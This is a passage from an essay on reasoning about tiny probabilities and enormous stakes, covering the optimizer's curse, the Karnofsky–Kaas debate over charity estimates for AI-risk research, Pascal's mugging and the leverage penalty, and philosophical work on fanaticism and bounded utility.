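Another reason for donors to distrust a very high estimate is that they have usually picked it from many lower ones. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Muehlhauser explained it in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

Suppose several projects are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so a person who picks the project with the highest estimate will usually pick one that was overestimated. The chosen estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three projects, and by about 2 with 30.

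A commenter illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels were wrong by random amounts of up to 19 coins, and the highest was 60. A person who trusted the labels would choose the box labeled 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, this lowers expectations without changing which option looks best. It can change the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. An estimate for AI research, for example, is much less reliable than one for mosquito nets. Muehlhauser concluded that some scepticism was justified, using the example of Karnofsky looking at an analysis that gave work on AI risk an astronomical expected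 value.

How sceptical to be depends on how rough the estimates are. If they are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best-looking of 30 equally good causes will look about 100 times better than it is. Correcting Salamon's estimate for a 100-fold exaggeration gives a cost of about $12 per life, still far below the $1,000 that Kaas assumed for aid. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, the exaggeration is about 10,000-fold, which would eliminate the advantage over aid.

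Some of Muehlhauser's readers complained that he had not said which prior to use. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) also criticised the Bayesian remedy as a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a difficult problem with a harder one. Choosing a prior for the value of every possible project is hard.

### Kaas's reply

The Institute paid Kaas to write his 2013 reply to Karnofsky, which he posted on LessWrong under the name steven0461. He began by showing that Karnofsky's basic point was correct. In his example, a charity wants to invent "metawidgets". A donation is worth 0 if metawidgets are impossible (a 49.99% chance), 1 if they are mildly useful (50%), and 100 if they do something wonderful, such as curing lung cancer (0.01%). The mildly useful outcome contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the wonderful outcome contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50:1.

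Now suppose an analysis values the donation at 100. The analysis gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. The probability that it gives 100 is therefore two-thirds if the true value is 100 and one-sixth if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the ratio of the contributions changes from 50:1 to 50:4. The expected value of the donation is still only about 0.54.

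The cure matters so little here because it started with a probability of one in 10,000. If that probability had been one in 100, the cure would have contributed twice as much as the mildly useful outcome before the analysis and eight times as much afterwards. Kaas mainly argued that Karnofsky needed extremely low priors to reach his conclusion, and that nobody had good grounds for them.

He also warned against counting a prior twice. Karnofsky's formula assumes that the estimate is raw, like an average of restaurant reviews. But a researcher who finds a surprisingly high number will often reduce it before publishing because it looks too good to be true. A donor who then adjusts the published figure for the same reason makes the same correction twice. Kaas thought this risk was real but less important than the choice of prior.

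The normal distribution makes very large values almost impossible. In Karnofsky's model, a true value of 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean, and its probability density is e⁻⁵⁰ times the density at the mean, or about one part in 5 × 10²¹. Overcoming a factor that small takes about 72 bits of evidence. Kaas suggested testing whether someone holds such a prior with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. A person who would start to change their mind after a few dozen heads in a row does not have a prior as low as the model requires.

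Past experience also contradicts the normal prior. Kaas quoted Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands should be more than four standard deviations above the middle, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Shulman also turned the model into a mock proof that humanity is doomed, a conclusion nobody should be able to draw from a distribution of charities. If humanity had a good chance of a long future, some ways of protecting it, such as tracking asteroids, would be immensely cost-effective. Under the prior, practically nothing is immensely cost-effective, so humanity must not have a good chance of a long future.

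Karnofsky had said that his argument would also work with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Very large values are much less rare in such a distribution, and they raise the average well above the median. Suppose one standard deviation among charities is a factor of ten, and a rough estimate, whose error has a standard deviation of a factor of 100, puts one charity at 10,000 times as good as the median one. After adjustment, its expected value is about 50 times that of the median charity. With an estimate of a million times, it would be about 130 times. The adjustment is still very large, but larger claims are no longer worth less than smaller ones.

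Kaas next compared the cost of a programme against extinction with the cost of aid. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a one in a million chance per century. If such an impact would kill everyone, and the population is about ten billion, preventing it for a century saves an expected 10,000 living people and a millionth of humanity's future. Astronomers had spent about $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of that size. Each $10,000 therefore saved one life and one part in ten billion of the future, while aid would have saved about ten lives for the same money. The asteroid survey was the better investment if humanity's whole future is worth at least ten times as much as the lives of everyone now living.

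This is good evidence against any prior that makes such returns practically impossible. It is weaker evidence for the Institute, because geologists can estimate how often large asteroids have hit the Earth and astronomers can check whether one is coming. No comparable record supports the estimate of eight lives per dollar.

Kaas replied that Salamon's figure did not need to be very reliable. If it is either correct or worthless, research on AI risk is still expected to save more living people than aid does, as long as the figure has at least about a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. He guessed that the figure was too high, but not by that much. This requirement is fairly low, but a critic might still doubt that a figure from a conference talk meets it. Treating the figure as either correct or worthless also ignores the possibility that the research does harm. Karnofsky believed that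 the Institute's approach to Friendly AI was dangerous, and Kaas agreed that donors would have to check this separately.

Karnofsky also argued that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past projects, and that few had delivered it. Kaas answered that if each project had a 10% chance of success, a few failures would be only moderate evidence against the estimates. He conceded that if preventing an AI catastrophe were so cheap, people would need to explain why nobody had already done it. His explanation was that the subject is confusing, spans many academic fields and sounds absurd. He admitted that these facts are also some evidence that the danger isn't real.

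Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of doing at least a certain amount of good falls faster than that amount rises. Kaas tried a distribution in which it does. In it, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, so the benefit rises by a factor of 100 while the probability falls by a factor of 1,000. But most of those million charities are not trying to do the most good possible, so a donor can quickly reject them. Kaas thought that if donors can find the best charity in a thousand, they can probably make a useful guess at the best thousandth of what remains. His example shows that a prior that falls this fast is not enough reason to dismiss an estimate of a very large benefit. Finding a good aid charity is still easier, because donors can measure its results.

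### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied that he had never meant to rule out charities with enormous potential benefits. His prior was about how good one action is compared with others, not about how many lives it saves. Suppose one donation has a one in ten billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one life. A donor comparing the two might overestimate the enormous benefit, but might also overlook the further good from saving a single life. The person saved may help others, and those effects might eventually have a small chance of changing humanity's future too.

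Kaas had already tried to estimate one such effect. He supposed that a country of 100 million people brings forward humanity's spread into space by a month, so saving one inhabitant brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. On his figures, a year's delay is about as bad as a one in several billion chance of extinction. A billion dollars of aid would then do as much for the distant future as a programme with a one in trillions chance of preventing extinction. He acknowledged that economic growth might also make the world safer or more dangerous, which could matter more than the delay.

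Karnofsky also denied that a very low probability must be a mistake. If someone picks a whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, at least one number must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing is ever that improbable. But the example also supports Kaas because, as with Price's lottery, a single ordinary report that a particular number was picked would be enough to make that pick likely.

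On the main point, Karnofsky wrote that he had always agreed with the title of Kaas's essay. Beckstead noted in the same discussion that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a priority of GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's programme for causes with less evidence behind them. Karnofsky objected to charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case that they could help. He suspected that he and Kaas still disagreed about how strong that case had to be and whether the Institute had made it.

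## Lowering the probability of a claim in proportion to its stakes

Karnofsky's formula shrinks a very large estimate because the estimate is unreliable. In 2007 Hanson had suggested dealing with enormous stakes more directly, by giving a claim a lower prior the more people it puts in one person's power. He was responding to a puzzle that Yudkowsky had posed but could not solve.

### The mugger's offer

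In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless Yudkowsky gives him five dollars. The Matrix, in the film of that name, is a simulated world whose inhabitants think it is real. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

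The complexity penalty makes the threat very improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of lives at stake. Yudkowsky suggested a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability barely changes it, so anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved should pay.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried more about an AI that simply acts on its calculations, because a philosopher might try the same trick on it as a joke, and it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat.

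Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue with smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, who values every extra day of happy life equally, however many he already has. The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸) for it. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

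Baumann (2009) pointed out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed to a probability, and can therefore always choose a large enough prize. Pascal had been more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the money in the wallet. He gave a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much, because he doubted that the man had it. To be safe from every offer, Pascal would have to lower his probability at least as fast as the prize grows, and would need a reason for doing so.

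Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* he wrote that he would willingly assign a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random stranger having such powers.

### Expected values that never settle

The complexity penalty can cancel a mugger's offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full description of the mugger, his world and his motives would probably be longer than that. For the penalty to cancel an offer of a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) lives, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, but one sentence is enough to define a googolplex.

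Suppose that for every number n, some scenario takes n bits to specify and puts 2 to the power of 2ⁿ lives at stake. The three-bit scenario has a prior of 1/8 and involves 256 lives, so it contributes 32 expected lives. The four-bit scenario contributes 4,096 and the five-bit one about 134 million. Each scenario adds more expected lives than all the simpler ones together, so the total grows without limit. A person who compares two actions by expected lives therefore gets no answer, even without a mugger.

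The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed how general it is. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. He assumed that these probabilities never fall below a limit that a computer program could calculate, as the complexity penalty allows.

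The proof starts with a numbered list of all computer programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B must repeatedly overtake every function that a program can compute, because for each such function, some program looks up its own place in the list and outputs a number larger than the function gives there. De Blanc assumed that the probabilities of the hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function. He could therefore construct an infinite series of hypotheses, all consistent with the agent's observations, whose utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge. He concluded that an agent with a computable utility function gets finite, well-defined expected utilities only if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

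De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. This time he assumed that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which he compared to a person caring about their perception of their family rather than the family itself. He mentioned several ways to avoid the result, including considering fewer hypotheses, but thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest.

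Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought the possibilities would cancel out, since the mugger might just as well kill everyone because he was paid. Yudkowsky answered that they would have to cancel exactly. A stranger who says he will kill people unless he is paid is at least slightly more likely to kill them for not being paid than for being paid, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference in probability determines which choice has the higher expected value.

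### Hanson's leverage penalty

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Hanson suggested that whether huge numbers of people get hurt probably has little to do with what a random person claims to be able to do. Vassar replied that this was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky then saw why. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives. A person picked at random from among them is almost certainly one of the many whose fate depends on someone else.

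Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. If only one person in N can decide the fate of N people, the prior probability of being that person is about 1/N. (He also worked out a version in which ten people share a decision and ten decisions affect each fate. This raises the figure to 100/N, which hardly matters for numbers of this size.) The size of the mugger's claim then cancels:

expected lives saved = (1/N) × N = 1

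If the stranger produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, the expected number of lives rises to a billion. This expected number is the same whether he claims to control 3↑↑↑3 people or 3↑↑↑↑3, so he gains nothing by claiming to control more.

Hanson's penalty is better than calling large disasters improbable. Earlier in the thread, Yudkowsky had recalled that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths must be unlikely. Hanson's penalty lowers only the prior chance of being one of the few people who could cause or prevent the ignition, not the chance of the ignition itself. A physicist working on the bomb had plenty of evidence of being one of those people.

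Vassar soon found a case that the penalty does not cover, in which the stranger threatens to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs do not have to decide how to respond to muggers, so a person who notices that they are a human with such a decision to make learns nothing surprising about their place among humans. Someone who cares about pigs would still face an enormous expected loss. Yudkowsky later proposed extending the penalty to everything that has causes and effects, but it would then no longer rest on the simple observation that people cannot all control one another.

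The programmer Wei Dai suggested changing the values instead of the probabilities. He would give each person less weight the more information it takes to locate them in the universe, so that the total weight of everyone in a scenario stays below the scenario's prior. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a giant arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai admitted that this was a serious problem, but noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

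### Evidence that can never be enough

*Pascal's Muggle*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, describes what could happen to someone who takes the leverage penalty literally. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the man he approaches refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky and displays a huge image of himself at a keyboard, while people in the street scream. The man agrees that the mugger has remarkable powers but still refuses to believe that the mugger will save a googolplex people, because the prior probability of being able to help so many is one in a googolplex.

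No evidence could change the man's mind. Yudkowsky estimated that a century of sensory experience could never supply a likelihood ratio of more than a 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, far less than the googolplex required, which has 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Long before the evidence became strong enough, it would be more likely that the man's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance.

Yudkowsky's second example is about a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. Her colleague calculates that if the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would be in a position to affect a googolplex people. He concludes that the equations must be wrong, which means rejecting a well-tested theory because of what people might eventually do with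 it.

The mugger's victim can partly escape this problem. After the sky opens, the probability that he can save all those people is still negligible, but it is at least a billion times higher than before. The expected benefit has risen to at least a billion lives, so he should pay. His actions then respond sensibly to the evidence, even though he never comes to believe the mugger.

### Humanity's own leverage

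The same penalty seems to threaten the Institute's case, because it implies that a few people on Earth may decide whether a vast future exists. Yudkowsky estimated the size of the penalty. He supposed that humanity could reach galaxies containing about 10⁸⁰ atoms and, very loosely, turn them into 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. If they share responsibility for that future, and up to ten such decisions can affect each later life, the prior probability of being one of them is:

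10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, since 10⁶⁸ is about 2²²⁶. Human eyes send the brain about a megabit every second, so that much evidence is easily available. On these assumptions, the experiences a person has when looking around an ordinary room belong to only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, so the likelihood ratio is about 10⁶⁹.

A person who works to prevent extinction may hold the more unusual belief that they are one of perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving the future. Being one of 10,000 among 10¹¹ people adds another factor of 10⁷ to the improbability, or about 23 bits. Nearly all the improbability comes from being an early inhabitant of Earth, which nobody seriously doubts. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that the penalty is no reason to dismiss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable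 permanent disaster. He objected to critics who accept a tiny prior without question and then explain away all the evidence by saying that people who think they are important are usually deluded, since by that standard the critics should also doubt that they live on Earth.

Yudkowsky's calculation shows that a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ can be overcome, but the view from a room is evidence only that a person lives early in human history, not that 10⁸⁰ centuries of life will follow. If humanity dies out after 10¹² people, one person in ten is among the first 10¹¹, whereas in his large future the proportion is one in 10⁶⁹. Anyone who applies the leverage penalty consistently should therefore take their own early position as very strong evidence that the future will be small.

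This is the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday argument. A reader of the 2007 essay had already warned that Hanson's suggestion would commit people to accepting it. The argument helps the Institute's case by implying that extinction is more likely, but weakens it by greatly reducing how much anyone can gain by preventing a particular disaster. Yudkowsky acknowledged worrying about what his proposal might imply for such problems.

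The other 23 bits are open to a more ordinary objection. Donors can see that they are giving to a charity that works on extinction risk, but they can't see whether its work will succeed. Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute were mostly about its chances of success.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about his own solution

Yudkowsky thought the reasoning was too clever if a victim saw the sky torn open and paid while still thinking it almost impossible that the money would do any good. He said that in that situation he would conclude his original prior was mistaken. If someone gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky would instead ask how he had arrived at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and whether the evidence was weaker than it looked.

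Yudkowsky admitted that this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating. He defended it by arguing that people lack the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply, so they sometimes discover that a prior was wrong. But the evidence has to appear first, so a mugger cannot raise the probability of his claim merely by asking people to imagine how they would react to a hole in the sky. This is a sensible rule for a person, though Yudkowsky conceded that he had not specified exactly how an AI should follow it.

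The leverage penalty also doesn't make the expected values converge by itself. If the scenario for each possible number of people contributes one expected life, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, so that more complicated scenarios contribute less. He called the combination his best current idea, and described the problem as "semi-open" before changing this to "wide-open".

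### A chain of good bargains

Philosophers have mostly studied the problem without assuming any particular rule for setting priors. They use the term fanaticism for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is worth any finite sacrifice. Beckstead, who had debated probabilities with Karnofsky in 2010, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later proved that every alternative has an unpleasant consequence. In their example from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise immediate death. In the calculation in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, he then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on.

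| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the prize by ten for a very small increase in risk. But a person who accepts all of them gives up a 99% chance of ten billion years of happy life and will almost certainly die at once.

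There are three ways to respond. A person can accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call being reckless. They can refuse one of the swaps, but then they are timid, since they pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or they can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first, which makes their preferences non-transitive. If they prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil could charge them a small fee to go back to the first and then lead them through the same swaps again.

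Francis's summary of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

### Bounding the value of outcomes

One of Yudkowsky's readers, Neel Krishnaswami, proposed a bounded utility function that replaces every value v with v/(v + 1). A value of 1 becomes 0.5, a value of 99 becomes 0.99, and no value reaches 1. Bostrom's mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, so under this function his offer could never have an expected utility of more than 10⁻¹⁶.

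Krishnaswami thought people would lose nothing by the change because it keeps outcomes in the same order. It does so for outcomes people are sure to get, but it changes how they rank gambles. Someone who already has 99 units, worth 0.99, would refuse a gamble with a 98% chance of a prize, however large, and a 2% chance of losing everything, because no prize can make the gamble worth more than 0.98. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.

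If the bound applies to the total value of the world, the importance of today's choices also depends on remote history. With Krishnaswami's function, adding one unit of value to a world that contains none raises its utility by 0.5, but adding one to a world that already contains 99 raises it by about 0.0001. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) counts this dependence among the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism. A person deciding whether a gamble to help people now is worthwhile might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

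### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to escape the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a forum discussion, lists defenders of this approach going back to the mathematician Jean d'Alembert in 1761 and the naturalist Buffon in 1777. A common argument for it is that expected value is a good guide for someone who can take a gamble many times, because the wins and losses then average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen when the chance of winning is one in 10¹⁶. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong essay, looks for a principled threshold but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

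With a threshold, the right choice also depends on how people group their decisions. Salamon estimated that each dollar spent on AI risk lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in a billion. A donor with a threshold of one in a million would see no value in giving $100, because it changes the risk by only one in ten million. Ten thousand such donors together would lower the risk by one in a thousand, well above the threshold. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

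Wilkinson's other main objection applies to anyone who rejects fanaticism, with or without an explicit threshold. It uses a list of probabilities that falls from 1 to nearly 0 in very small steps. If no prize at the bottom of the list can beat a modest prize at the top, then, according to a summary of his paper, the list contains two neighbouring probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than even a tiny prize at the higher one. The two can be as close together as anyone likes, so a difference in probability too small to measure would outweigh any amount of good.

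### Accepting that tiny chances can dominate

Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, was less convinced. He examined the argument from remote times and places, and a related argument about people who know in advance how they would choose if they learned more. He found that the general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles still support it.

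*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to see whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. A gang of muggers now preys on people who maximise expected utility. In the first example, half of the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell which kind he is facing and guesses at random, so the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for his guess and offers a prize that would make the expected return on his wallet 1.5 happy days if the guess were right.

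If Pascal guesses a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the prize is really worth about 0.75 days, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the prize is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest to him and pay those who seem less honest. In the first case, a larger offer would also succeed. Bostrom's mugger offered 100 times the value of the wallet, and that offer would still be worth about 50 times the wallet after the correction.

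Russell concluded from this that people choosing between mosquito nets and a very speculative project may need to scale down their estimates of tiny probabilities. If those estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, they are about five times too high on average. But any such correction is a finite factor, so a large enough prize will always overcome it.

Some philosophers prefer to keep expected value for ordinary decisions and give it up for extreme ones. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), responded to Beckstead and Thomas by arguing that people may set decision theory aside when it gives absurd results for huge values. Kruel had wanted much the same freedom in 2011. Neither gives a rule for recognising when decision theory stops working. The chain of tickets shows why such a rule is hard to find, since no single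 swap looks like the place to stop.

The question remains open. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, a book on decisions made for moral reasons, weighs the arguments for and against fanaticism. The problem also arises without magic or numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger begins with published estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion people could live in that period, and a one in a quadrillion chance of saving them all would save ten lives in expectation.

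Balfour's numbers are a problem for Institute supporters who relied on a tiny chance of success, but less so for Yudkowsky, who expected people alive today to find many opportunities to affect the future with a better chance than that.

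## Allowing for error in the argument itself

The leverage penalty and the bounded utility function both correct the expected-value calculation but still rely on it. Kruel thought people should be slower to act on any such calculation, because the theory behind it might contain undiscovered mistakes. He posted *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* on LessWrong as XiXiDu in December 2011, and it drew about a hundred comments, including one from Yudkowsky.

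### The cost of being wrong

Kruel called Bayes' theorem, expected utility and Solomonoff induction reasonable heuristics. But an AI that followed them strictly might fail in strange ways, for instance by paying Pascal's mugger. He asked why people should trust themselves with the same tools if they wouldn't trust a superhuman machine that reasoned this way. He compared the theory of rationality to general relativity, which improves on Newton but breaks down when physicists apply it to the beginning of the universe.

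He still wanted people to use their best methods. But when a long chain of inference recommended something extraordinary, he would worry most about the consequences of a mistake and put far more trust in empirical evidence and intuition. In the comments he turned this into a rule that a person should lower the value of the recommended action by as much as intuition suggests and, if the action still comes out best, take it and ignore the intuition.

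Kruel supported the Institute's research. One commenter asked what drastic actions he was objecting to, since people on LessWrong did little about AI except conduct or fund research. Kruel answered that he was mainly worried about the future, when people who thought a disaster was imminent might do something incredibly stupid to prevent it.

Ordinary expected value already supports much of this. Suppose a drastic measure would save 1,000 lives if the argument for it is sound and kill 1,000 people if it is not. The measure is worth taking only if the argument has a better than even chance of being sound. If a mistake would kill only one person, a chance of about one in 1,000 is enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws the more familiar lesson that a large possible harm lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after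 NASA had dismissed its engineers' concerns. Delaying a launch does far less harm than losing a crew. Kruel was thinking of precautions that could themselves be disastrous, and an expected value calculation accounts for that danger if it includes the harm a mistaken precaution would do.

Kruel's rule goes further, because it lets intuition decide the size of the discount. A commenter called TheOtherDave asked what Kruel was comparing the formal methods to. If a method is more reliable than intuition, its faults are a reason to look for a better method rather than go back to intuition. Kruel agreed that people should test and improve their methods, but TheOtherDave pointed out that they still have to choose what to do in the meantime. Kruel said he had no answer and admitted that his own intuition was often badly wrong.

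Another commenter worried that people who hold a theory for a long time start to find its conclusions natural, so their intuition may no longer work as a warning when they need one. The commenter suggested keeping a copy of one's old intuitions and checking new judgements against it. Nobody can really do this, but the worry is serious for Kruel, because the people most likely to act on a theory are those whose intuitions it has already changed.

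### Whether a critic must find the flaw

Yudkowsky replied that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to say which premise or step in the reasoning they reject. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen as someone who rejected cryonics without feeling obliged to reject any of Hanson's premises.

The commenter CronoDAS answered that it is usually much easier to see that a conclusion is wrong than to find the mistake. He probably couldn't find the flaw in most designs for a perpetual motion machine, but he could still conclude that the machine wouldn't work. Paul Crowley, another commenter, interpreted Yudkowsky's demand more mildly. In his reading, people may reject a conclusion without finding the flaw, but their failure to find it should bother them because it shows that they don't understand something important about the subject.

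Kruel could also point out that in 2007 Yudkowsky himself refused to pay Pascal's mugger, even though he couldn't say which step of the reasoning was wrong.

The argument may have no faulty step. Small doubts about each premise add up, so a person can believe every premise and still think the conclusion is probably false.

A valid argument shows only that its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. Overcoming Bias' *Knowing your argumentative limitations* made this point about Yudkowsky's case for utilitarianism. Even if he had proved that utilitarianism conflicts with people's intuitions about very small harms, he would not have shown which to give up, because that depends on which has more independent support. CronoDAS can dismiss a perpetual motion machine because the conservation of energy has far better support than any inventor's drawing. A critic who rejects the Institute's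 conclusion without naming a flaw has no comparably well-supported law to rely on.

### Two attitudes to a convincing argument

*Taking Ideas Seriously*, a 2010 essay that Will Newsome has since disowned, illustrates the ideal that Kruel was resisting. Its example is a person who loses their religion and then has to rethink many other things. Newsome thought that most scientists keep their beliefs in separate compartments, whereas Yudkowsky took the Singularity seriously when he first read about it, rather than calling it neat and going on to study string theory.

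One reader defended mental compartments by comparing them to those in warships, which stop damage from spreading. He had read a professional biochemist's book, which argued at length that gradual evolution could not have produced the machinery of cells, and he thought he could refute every argument in it within five minutes. He believed the biochemist's religion had leaked into his science. Everyone holds some bad ideas, so a person who follows all of them to their conclusions will sometimes do real harm. Another reader replied that compartments would be a bad design if they led the crew to leave small holes unrepaired.

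Alexander defended something close to Kruel's position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument, and said that the Center for Applied Rationality, which Salamon had co-founded to teach reasoning, existed largely to find or create people with that skill. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that creating more such people would be a terrible idea.

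Alexander had once read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them won him back to Velikovsky. He stopped switching sides only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

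He pointed out that this is good Bayesian reasoning. If false theories in some field sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convincing argument shouldn't change anyone's belief. Even if 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones sound convincing, a convincing case raises a prior of 10% only to about 11%.

Alexander thought taking ideas seriously was the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, and should be the last skill anyone learns. He suggested that clever engineers who have never been fooled by a bad argument may be easier to recruit into terrorism. He was still glad that some people lack this learned helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

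After Slate Star Codex republished the essay, a law student wrote that while researching the history of eugenics they had found very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Pierce Butler was the only dissenter, and he gave no reasons. He was right to reject the conclusion, even though he didn't name a faulty premise. But the student also thought Butler was wrong about everything else, which makes him a poor example to use in favour of judging by intuition.

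Other readers thought Alexander gave up too easily. One had been confused about strong AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to researchers until she had a view she trusted. She advised people who come across a strange but interesting claim to start with Wikipedia and one scholarly paper. Readers also raised the idea of testing claims against reality. Alexander replied that this is the difficult part, because people can choose which of several conflicting studies to believe.

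His advice works best where there is an expert consensus. In 2013 there was no consensus on the Institute's claim like that of the archaeology professors, so a listener who ignored the arguments had only a prior to rely on, and people disagreed enormously about what that prior should be.

### Putting the chance of error into the calculation

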